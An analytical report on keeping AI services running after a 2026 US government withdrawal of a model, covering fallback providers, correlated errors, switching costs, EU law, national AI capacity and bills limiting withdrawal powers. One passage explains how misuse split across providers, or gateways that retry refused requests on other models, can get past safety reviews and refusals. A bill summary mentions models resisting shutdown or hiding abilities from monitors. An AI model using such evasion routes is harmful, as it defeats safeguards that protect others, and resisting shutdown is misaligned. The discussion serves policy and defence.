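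The vendor therefore has to keep testing the reserve model's answers. It could invent 200 patient notes, decide what an acceptable letter for each must contain, and run them through both models every week and after every change to the instructions. If 95 per cent of the main model's letters are acceptable, 200 notes per model give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reserve whose rate is 87 per cent. Detecting a rate of 90 per cent with the same probability takes about 430 notes per model. The vendor should also send the reserve a little live traffic, since these tests do not show whether the account can handle a full day's work.

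A hosted gateway is also a chokepoint. It holds the customer's API keys for every provider, so a government that can pressure the gateway's operator can cut off access to all of them at once. A company that runs open-source gateway software on its own machines avoids this particular dependence.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose each provider has a 2 per cent chance each year of a withdrawal that affects it alone, and there is a 1 per cent chance of one order that covers every provider in the country. If p is the first chance and c the second, the chance that all n domestic providers fail in the same year is

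P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If there is a 1 per cent chance that a government makes all its domestic providers unavailable at once, and each provider otherwise has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, then a customer with one provider has about a 3 per cent chance of losing service (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02). With three providers, the chance is about 1 per cent (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000008). Adding a fallback outside that government's jurisdiction that works 95 per cent of the time when needed reduces the chance to about 0.05 per cent (0.01 × 0.05).

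| Arrangement | Chance of losing every model in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 domestic provider | 2.98% | 34 years |
| 2 domestic providers | 1.04% | 96 years |
| 3 domestic providers | 1.00% | 100 years |
| 10 domestic providers | 1.00% | 100 years |
| 1 domestic provider and a foreign fallback | 0.15% | 670 years |
| 3 domestic providers and a foreign fallback | 0.05% | 2,000 years |

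A second domestic provider removes almost two-thirds of the risk, and it would have been enough in June, when the order covered one company. A third adds almost no further protection. One domestic provider with a foreign fallback is nearly seven times safer than ten domestic providers.

The percentages are invented, and the 2026 record is too short to provide real ones. The formula also treats two withdrawals in the same year as simultaneous, although Fable was unavailable for only 19 days. This slightly overstates the risk for customers with two or three providers but does not affect the 1 per cent floor.

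The most important assumption is that the foreign fallback fails independently of the American models. A crisis serious enough for Washington to cut off every American model might also lead Beijing to restrict Chinese ones, or lead banks to stop payments between the two countries. If the fallback were unavailable in 30 per cent of such crises, the chance of losing everything would be 0.3 per cent, six times the figure in the table. A Chinese model hosted on an American cloud platform might not be independent at all. If the fallback were untested and worked only half the time, the chance of losing everything would be 0.5 per cent.

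Domestic providers can also share suppliers. Fideres, an economic consultancy, notes that Amazon has agreed to very large cloud deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer who picks those two as independent alternatives might depend on Amazon's data centres for both.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Some organisations use a second provider to check the first one's answers, which works only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On a harder set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies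 and had different designs.

Those models are now old, but later tests have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. That evidence is less reliable, because the models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google model shared more of its errors with a large Alibaba model than a smaller Alibaba model did.

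Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of answers wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second model also fails on half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong 2.5 per cent of the time. They would often give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error.

Shared errors do little harm to continuity and can even help, since a backup that behaves like the main model is easier to switch to. They matter more for the covert influence described earlier. If state media text on the open web has shifted several companies' models in the same direction, a user who compares their answers will see that they agree.

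### What can move from one provider to another

An AI product is more than a model, and some of its parts move more easily than others.

| Layer | Common standard | Who controls it | What a switch still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | OpenAI's chat format, which many other companies accept | OpenAI | Changing settings that the new model rejects |
| Tool connections | Model Context Protocol | Agentic AI Foundation | Checking that the new model uses the tools correctly |
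| Prompts | None, but they are plain text | The customer | Testing and sometimes rewriting |
| Agent software | None | Its developer, who may be the provider | Testing, and perhaps different software |
| Fine-tuned models | None for closed models | The provider | Training again from the original examples |
| Stored memory | None | Whoever stores it | Exporting and converting it |
| Test suite | None | The customer | Running it on the new model |

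Other companies adopted OpenAI's request format because so much software already used it. Nobody designed it as an industry standard, and no neutral body governs it. The format covers the basic exchange, but a replacement model may reject a setting that the old one accepted, such as a limit on the length of the answer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets different AI applications use the same tools. A small program called an MCP server gives each tool's name, purpose and required inputs to any application that follows the protocol. The vendor could write one server for the clinic's appointment calendar and keep it when it changed models. Connecting four AI applications to 20 tools could need 80 connectors without a shared protocol, but needs only four clients and 20 servers with one. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024. In December 2025 it handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation,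 a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot supported the protocol. The Linux Foundation is American, but developers can keep using the published specification whatever a government does to the foundation.

Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a customer's own examples, creates the strongest tie to a provider. The provider of a closed model normally keeps the tuned weights, so a customer who switches can take only the examples. A customer who tunes an open-weight model can move the tuned model to another host.

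*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated chat history, and the personalisation built on it, among the reasons users stay with a provider. Even if this memory is copied exactly, a different model may not behave the same way. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored state and measured how well they followed their rules under pressure. Changing the model changed compliance by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. That is a small difference for drafting letters, but more serious for an agent that must never send a patient's notes to the wrong address.

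The test suite is the layer a customer controls completely, and it shows whether all the others have survived a move.

### Measured losses when prompts and agents move

Prompts, the written instructions a model receives, usually lose little effectiveness when moved to another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that system prompts tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts that researchers had drawn from a model's own work raised its scores by 3.5 points on average, while prompts drawn from a different model's work raised them by 1.3. Some combinations still do badly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts between models in 49 pairs, and the moved prompts helped in 31 and hurt in 16. The prompt with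 the largest gain on its own model hurt five of the seven others.

Agents lose far more. An agent works through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, returns error messages and decides when to stop. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses that accept any of them. The table shows the percentage of 63 hard command-line tasks that each pair completed.

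| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

If a company had built its agent on PI with GPT-6 Astra and then lost that model, switching only the model to Claude would halve its success rate from 60 to 30 per cent. Switching to OpenHands as well would bring the rate to 57 per cent. Preparing a backup for an agent therefore means preparing a model and a harness together. Each task is worth 1.6 percentage points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The models' results were much closer on the two easier sets of tasks.

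The causes were often mundane. OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating the same failing action. It stopped Kimi K3 for this reason 48 times, usually because K3 kept sending an editing command without the text to insert. PI sets no time limit on commands, so some agents waited for a reply that never came. Faults like these can be fixed, but someone has to find them before an emergency.

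Some models lose less performance than others when the harness changes. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8's success rate ranged from 92 per cent in Anthropic's own harness to 70 per cent in OpenAI's, while GLM-5.1's stayed within a point across four harnesses. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model also performs well across harnesses, though the company has an interest in that finding. A customer can reduce the problem by choosing a harness that works reasonably well with several models over one that works best with a single model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the OpenCode harness had the best overall fit across three models.

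### How prepared organisations are

Providers retire old models regularly, which gives better evidence on switching than the single political withdrawal of 2026. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82 per cent of these moves came after the model's shutdown date, and the median move was 39 days after it. The providers had announced most of the dates at least two months ahead.

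The amount of work depended on how much the developers had built around the model. The typical change added 6 lines of code for software that only sent prompts, 63 for agents and 693 for fine-tuned models. In 94 per cent of cases the developer had written the model's name directly into the program, so changing it meant editing and releasing new code. Only 3 per cent already had a gateway or similar layer. Those developers had less to change, but 70 per cent of them still moved after the shutdown. 8 per cent went to a different provider, and another 16 per cent added a second one alongside the first.

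Public code includes abandoned and hobby projects, and reviewers judged only 40 per cent of the late changes to be repairs to a broken product. Still, late moves were common even in popular projects. Longer notice helped a great deal. After a year's notice, 13 per cent moved late, but after 60 to 76 days' notice most did, up to 97 per cent in one case. In June, Fable's customers lost the model within about five hours of the government's letter. An unprepared switch can also go badly wrong without anyone noticing. After its model disappeared, one program in Kim's study went on identifying every dog as a golden retriever.

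A well-prepared switch is possible. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the American company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month. Staff started with 11 models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, licences and cost. They first dropped two that could not reliably produce the required output format, then others that were less accurate or slower. They also judged 146 answers by hand to learn how far they could trust automatic scoring, and they can reuse those judgements in the next switch. They chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests with files. For Nova 2 Lite, neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a prompt clearly better than the old one.

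Both replacements answered more questions correctly than the original. But Verint was replacing a small, old model with newer ones, whereas a company that loses the best model available has to accept a worse one. Verint's main choice was also a Chinese model, which could become a problem under the proposals before Congress if Verint sells to federal agencies.

Fideres expects switching to become harder as companies accumulate workflows, connectors, tuned agents and staff who know one provider's products. It also says AI could make switching easier by converting those workflows automatically. There is a hint of this in Kim's data, where 43 per cent of the code changes credited an AI assistant as co-author. But AI assistants can also create new ties to a provider. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) warns that code written by AI may bring in one provider's services before the developers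 have chosen a provider.

Customers seem to pay more to avoid switching, or at least did in 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, from May to September that year. It puts their average price at $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models. Better quality may explain much of that difference. Chinese models later gained ground on OpenRouter, which shows that developers do switch when the price difference is large enough.

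### The EU Data Act

The European Union has made switching a legal right for customers of cloud services. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, defines a data processing service as one that gives customers on-demand access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* sets out what a provider's contract must allow:

- The customer can start a switch with no more than two months' notice.
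- The provider then has at most 30 days to complete the move, and must keep the service running and help during that time. If 30 days is technically impossible, it must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months.
- The customer can take its inputs, outputs and related data, though not the provider's own assets or trade secrets. It has at least 30 more days to retrieve them.
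- From 12 January 2027 the provider can no longer charge for the switch.

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees, their own migration costs and charges for moving data between services used in parallel. The ban on switching fees therefore helps customers who change providers more than those who keep a second one in reserve. The difference hardly matters for text, because a million three-kilobyte letters come to three gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar to move at usual cloud prices.

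Whether the Act covers AI models depends on how a company sells them. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that it probably covers an API that businesses pay for by use and can scale at will, and more clearly covers models on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. A consumer chatbot probably falls outside it. Gauci compares it to a music streaming service, an example from the Commission's guidance, because customers of that service pay for music and not for computing. The clinic's letter software might fall outside for the same reason, although the API behind it would be covered. Providers have lighter duties for a system they build mainly for one customer. The answers in the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) are not an official position, so the courts will have to settle the boundary.

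Gauci also finds no way under the Act to obtain a model's weights or training data. A clinic that switched providers could therefore take its notes and letters but not the model that wrote them. A fine-tuned model is harder to classify, because the customer's examples shaped it but it consists largely of the provider's weights.

The Act was written for orderly departures, with notice and transition periods that add up to about three months. It offers little help when a foreign government orders a provider to stop the same evening. Its value is that it makes leaving beforehand cheaper. The Act also requires providers to publish which jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under, but this could mislead a cautious buyer, since Amazon's servers in Stockholm did not keep Fable available in June.

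The EU's switching rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). An April draft would have exempted many customised services under older contracts from most of the switching duties.

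### What a second provider costs

Every extra model needs its own tests, contract, security review and adjustments. In the earlier example, a company that had prepared a fallback saved 51,000 in a 19-day withdrawal compared with one that migrated afterwards. If such a withdrawal has a 3 per cent chance each year, preparation is worth about 1,500 a year, less than the cost of a few days of an engineer's time. Political risk alone therefore rarely justifies a fallback for a small company. But the same fallback covers ordinary outages, price rises and model retirements, and Casey and colleagues say retirements force a change of model roughly every 12 months. Larger organisations can spread the cost over many products.

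Using a second provider exposes confidential data to another company. If each provider has a 1 per cent yearly chance of leaking it, using three raises the chance of at least one leak to almost 3 per cent. A foreign fallback can also put the data under a second government's laws. The clinic that adds a Chinese company's API to escape American orders exposes its notes to Chinese law, whereas running the same weights on a European host would largely avoid both problems. The vendor can limit the exposure by testing with invented notes and sending real ones to the reserve only when the main provider fails. That conflicts with the advice to keep some live traffic on the reserve, so the vendor might send only its least sensitive requests there. Leaving the reserve account idle is also risky, because a sudden burst of thousands of requests can look like the use of a stolen key, and the provider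 may suspend the account.

Using several providers also makes misuse harder to detect, which puts other people at risk. The 2025 hacking campaign ran through Anthropic's service, but a more careful group could use one provider to look for weaknesses, a second to write code and a third to sort stolen files. Each request would resemble ordinary security work. Suppose every provider reviews an account after 20 suspicious requests in a day. An attacker who sends 60 through one provider that day would trigger a review, but one who sends 15 through each of four providers would not. An attacker could also use the strongest closed model for difficult but innocent-looking steps, and an open model without safeguards for the rest.

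A gateway can make this easier by hiding from the provider who is making each request. If the operator has set the gateway to try another model after each refusal, it automatically passes a refused request from model to model until one with weak enough safeguards answers. Operators can prevent that by treating a safety refusal as final, but then lawful users can't get an answer from another model when the first refuses by mistake.

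The gateway's operator sees all the pieces and could look for patterns across them, but that makes the operator a good target for a government that wants to read users' requests. Providers could instead warn each other about suspicious customers. If they shared names and acted on them automatically, one false or politically motivated report could shut a customer out of every provider at once, which is what a second contract is meant to prevent. They could reduce that danger by sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers behind it, and letting each company judge its own customers.

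## National capacity, access guarantees and legal limits

An organisation can sign with a second provider or keep a spare model, but only governments can build national computing centres, bargain with Washington or change American law. The June order left foreign governments with a choice, as Froman describes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Their people can build on American models they could lose at any time, or on domestic and open models that are slightly less capable. Froman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks some countries may well accept the weaker models.

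### Training a model and running one

Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe very different projects, such as training their own frontier model or running someone else's model on computers they control. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for both, and for some cheaper measures.

| Project | Rough cost | What the country gains |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for the computers | A current model that no foreign government can withdraw |
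| Run an open or licensed model for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback when a foreign service stops |
| Adapt an open model to national languages | Under $10 million per model | Better service in languages that large companies neglect |
| Test models and train specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Staff who can judge and operate the models |

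These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but better ones would not close the gap between the first two rows, and the gap widens with time. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, while better methods halve the computing needed for a fixed level of ability roughly every eight months. A country can therefore nearly always afford to build an old model, but keeping up with the newest ones costs more every year. If a country matches a model that cost $1 billion to train, then at these rates the same ability would cost about $125 million two years later, and the newest model would cost about $5.8 billion.

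Most states can afford to run a model. At the price per accelerator given earlier, $50 million would buy 15 to 26 clusters of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, not counting electricity and staff. A closed model could also run on a country's own machines, as Claude Gov does on the Pentagon's, if the provider agreed. But the provider would have to send the weights abroad. The US government could forbid that more easily than remote use, because export law applies more clearly to weights.

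Britain has mostly chosen the cheaper projects. It has committed £2 billion to expanding its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster of 100,000 accelerators draws 130 to 180. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain cannot, on its own, buy continued access to American frontier models.

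### Foreign partners in national projects

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracks have at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. The Center concluded that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly move their dependence to another layer of American technology.

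Some partners create more dependence than others. A company that only sells a supercomputer cannot switch it off afterwards, but one that operates the machine or supplies its software updates might be able to. The percentage is therefore a warning sign, but it does not measure how many projects the US government could stop.

Even the richest national AI programmes depend on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. To get American chips and a planned five-gigawatt campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The European Union wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Even five would hold about 500,000 processors in total, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest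 site. Europe would still import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity.

India and Kenya have more modest goals. India supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for use in health and education. Kenya uses its geothermal power to attract foreign-run data centres. Neither programme would replace Claude or GPT if their providers withdrew access, but both cost less than developing a frontier model.

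### The November 2026 chip rule

A country that runs its own models still needs chips. The rule against Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also tightened Washington's control over what other countries can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on chip exports. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

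Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by an American law firm, sets out how it works:

- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
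- "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the department's scale of processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 processors. Linked data centres count together.
- The rule also covers resale and changes of use after delivery. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. There is an exception for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the seller reports the transaction.

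That exception favours American companies over governments trying to build national capacity. A seller needs a licence to supply chips for the Brazilian government's own data centre, but may only have to file a report to supply the same chips to an American cloud company for a data centre in São Paulo. The bureau says it is concerned about chips being diverted to China, and it can supervise an American owner more easily.

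A ministry that already has its chips could probably use them to run Chinese open-weight models for its own hospitals, because the remote-access control depends on whom the data centre serves, not on who made the model. But the ministry would need American approval to expand, and if 2 per cent of 1,000 processors failed each year, it would have 20 to replace annually.

The rule also formally deleted the Biden administration's short-lived export classification for AI model weights. That classification had a published threshold, so companies could tell whether it applied to them. The department kept the general powers behind its June letter to Anthropic, which had no published threshold.

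### Why Europe built Galileo

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

Europe had reason to build its own satellite navigation system even though it was an American ally and GPS was free. The US government could not prove that it would never use its power to restrict GPS, which it had chosen to keep, and a later president could revoke any promise. Losing navigation in a war would also do so much harm that even a small chance of it was worth paying to avoid. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are harder to believe, because private companies own the models and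 have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

The comparison with Galileo has limits because satellite navigation changes slowly. Galileo had to match GPS, which would be much the same ten years later, and a phone can use both at once. A national AI model competes with products that improve every few months, and people will not use it much if it is clearly worse. So although Galileo is good evidence that allies will pay for a duplicate system, it is only weak evidence that they could build one for frontier AI.

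### How much independence is worth buying

In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Allas (2026) argues that countries usually have more alternatives than the debate suggests. She cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that a few suppliers dominate. If Madagascar, which grows about 80 per cent of the world's natural vanilla, stopped exporting it, food companies would use synthetic vanillin. Countries can also make the same product in another way, return to older technology, or rebuild an industry from scratch at great expense.

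All of these have an equivalent in AI. A hospital can use another provider's model, have staff write the letters, or return to last year's software. Only a country that wants to rebuild from nothing has to train a frontier model. But China is the main supplier of frontier models outside the United States, and some governments would not accept Chinese models as a substitute for their most sensitive work.

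Allas treats independence as insurance. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing foreign models for several months, which would cost it $20 billion if it were unprepared. Its expected loss is $400 million a year. If the capacity to run open models at home would avoid 70 per cent of the damage, it would save an expected $280 million a year and be worth buying at $100 million a year. Training a competitive model every year might avoid 90 per cent of the damage, but that would save only another $80 million a year and could cost an extra $2 billion a year. The chance of a cut-off would have to be 50 per cent a year for the extra spending to break even.

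These figures are invented, and the insurance comparison is incomplete. Insurance does not make a fire less likely, but a fallback can make a threat less likely as well as less harmful, because a government that wants concessions will threaten the country that would be hurt most by losing access. Allas adds that domestic capability builds knowledge, skills and bargaining power even if nobody ever cuts the country off. Both points favour spending more than the simple sum suggests, but not enough to make up the difference between $80 million and $2 billion.

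Her example of partial independence is Britain's F-35 fighter jets. The British government says the jets have no off switch, but the United States could withhold software updates and spare parts, which would make them less capable over time. Similarly, a ministry with its own copy of a foreign model could keep working while it looked for a replacement.

### Promises of access

Soon after the June order, Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital official, went to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his main request to Washington was guaranteed access to American chips and models. France had dropped its objections to joining after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips. The EU received no assurance, even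 an informal one, about future access to American chips or models. The G7 countries also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to frontier models.

Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty reaction to a security scare by officials who had no better tool, and says Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. He may be right about the motive, but British and European users lost Fable even though nobody was trying to punish them. They needed a promise about how Washington would handle a security scare, because a promise never to coerce allies would not have helped.

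Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such a promise include published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the United States breaks it. The exemptions would need careful drafting. An exemption for "British citizens" would have been useless that evening in June, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. An exemption for named organisations, such as Britain's health service, could have worked, and the Commerce Department used that method when it let approved organisations back into Mythos on 26 June. Allies would have to agree the list in advance, and whoever drew it up would gain some power over which organisations kept access.

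Formal arrangements can also disappear quickly. The Biden administration's January 2025 export framework gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before its main obligations took effect. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, although a president might still claim an emergency.

A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Dutch company ASML, the world's leading maker of machines that print advanced chips, as an example of the strengths allies could bring to a negotiation. The assurance France obtained helps because it leaves Europe freer to decide where ASML's machines go. Using this leverage would hurt Europe too, so it is better suited to preventing a cut-off than to ending one.

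An ally that already held a copy of the weights, with the right to run the model if the service stopped, could rely less on trust. The US government would then gain much less by withdrawing access. But copies abroad could leak, and a government worried enough to restrict a model in June would hardly have agreed to let several allies store it.

### Three proposals to limit the power to withdraw models

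Any American law that limited this power would protect users at home and abroad without a separate deal for each country. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead the main attempt, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the House. Anthropic wrote its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

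| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model escaping control | Similar thresholds to the FRONTIER Act |
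| Notice to the provider | A phone call the same day | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | None required | The government must go to court |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | 45 days |
| Court review | Possible, but the order ended first | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds | After the order, in the D.C. Circuit | Before the order |
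| Status | Withdrawn on 30 June | Referred to committee on 23 July | Introduced on 23 July | Circulated privately, under revision |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could immediately issue an order restricting a company, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, see the information behind the order and make the Secretary justify it. To extend the restriction beyond the first 45 days, the Secretary would have to publish a final order, with redactions if necessary, and give the factual basis for it.

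Under the bill, Lutnick could still have cut off Fable the same evening in June if he had explained in writing why there was no time for notice. Anthropic would have learned the government's reasons and evidence much sooner. But Lutnick would have had 30 days to decide after a hearing request, so his decision could have come as late as 12 July even if Anthropic had applied at once. The actual restriction ended on 30 June. A court normally could not have reviewed the order by that date, because the bill bars judicial review until there is a final order.

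The bill's strongest limit is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any such restriction that did not follow the procedure. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause in similar terms. However, the clause covers only restrictions made for that reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military use, so the government could have argued that the clause did not apply. Anthropic would have replied that the real concern was a bypass that exposed hacking abilities, and a judge would have had to decide. The Pentagon's blacklisting, which concerned a supplier's reliability, would almost certainly fall outside the clause.

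Anthropic would also have struggled to use its best factual argument, that other public models could find the same software flaws. The bill defines the danger partly as help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available", which supports this argument. But its exemption for public information covers only information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents. Those incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing goals its developer did not intend, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. The provider would have to tell users about the order as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask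 the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The provider could then go to the D.C. Circuit, which took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

The June bypass would probably not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers were testing Fable and the bill excludes structured testing. The bill would not have stopped Lutnick's letter either, since it leaves other agencies' powers unchanged. It would therefore have given the government another way to withdraw a model without limiting the one it used. Lieu's bill does ask officials to consider moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which none of them planned for in June.

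Anthropic's draft bill limits the government's power the most. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). No other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the judge would not defer to the department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. An order would last 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

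In June, this would have put the government's evidence in front of a judge before any customer lost Fable, and the judge would have had to weigh the losses of companies such as Legion LegalTech. But the draft might not have covered Lutnick's letter, because he imposed a licence requirement without formally suspending the models. If the final wording covered only formal suspensions, an official could get the same result with another licence requirement.

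Safety advocates object that the draft would make a truly dangerous model too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim also criticises the draft for letting the outside evaluators who check models certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Hashim thinks Anthropic is protecting itself from an administration that has already punished it. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the text, although a company that has been through such an order may also know best where the law failed. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's published proposals into bill form for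 a few congressional offices that had asked for this. After the criticism, Cimino said the company would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

The FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill let only the provider challenge an order, so a customer like Legion or a foreign hospital would still depend on the provider's willingness to do so. An order under the FRONTIER Act could also apply to "categories of persons", which would let a Secretary cut off only foreigners. The Center for American Progress wants limits that apply whichever legal power an administration uses, including when it restricts open-weight models. Orders based on export concerns would then face the same limits as orders based on catastrophic risk, but this would also slow the government down when the export concern was real.

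None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two committees. Lieu introduced his bill, H.R. 9917, on the same day in July. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Semafor reported that the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before then was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing. Its text was not public, and Cruz described it as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, so it may do nothing to limit withdrawals. The president would also have to sign a bill giving up a power his administration has already used, unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode his veto.
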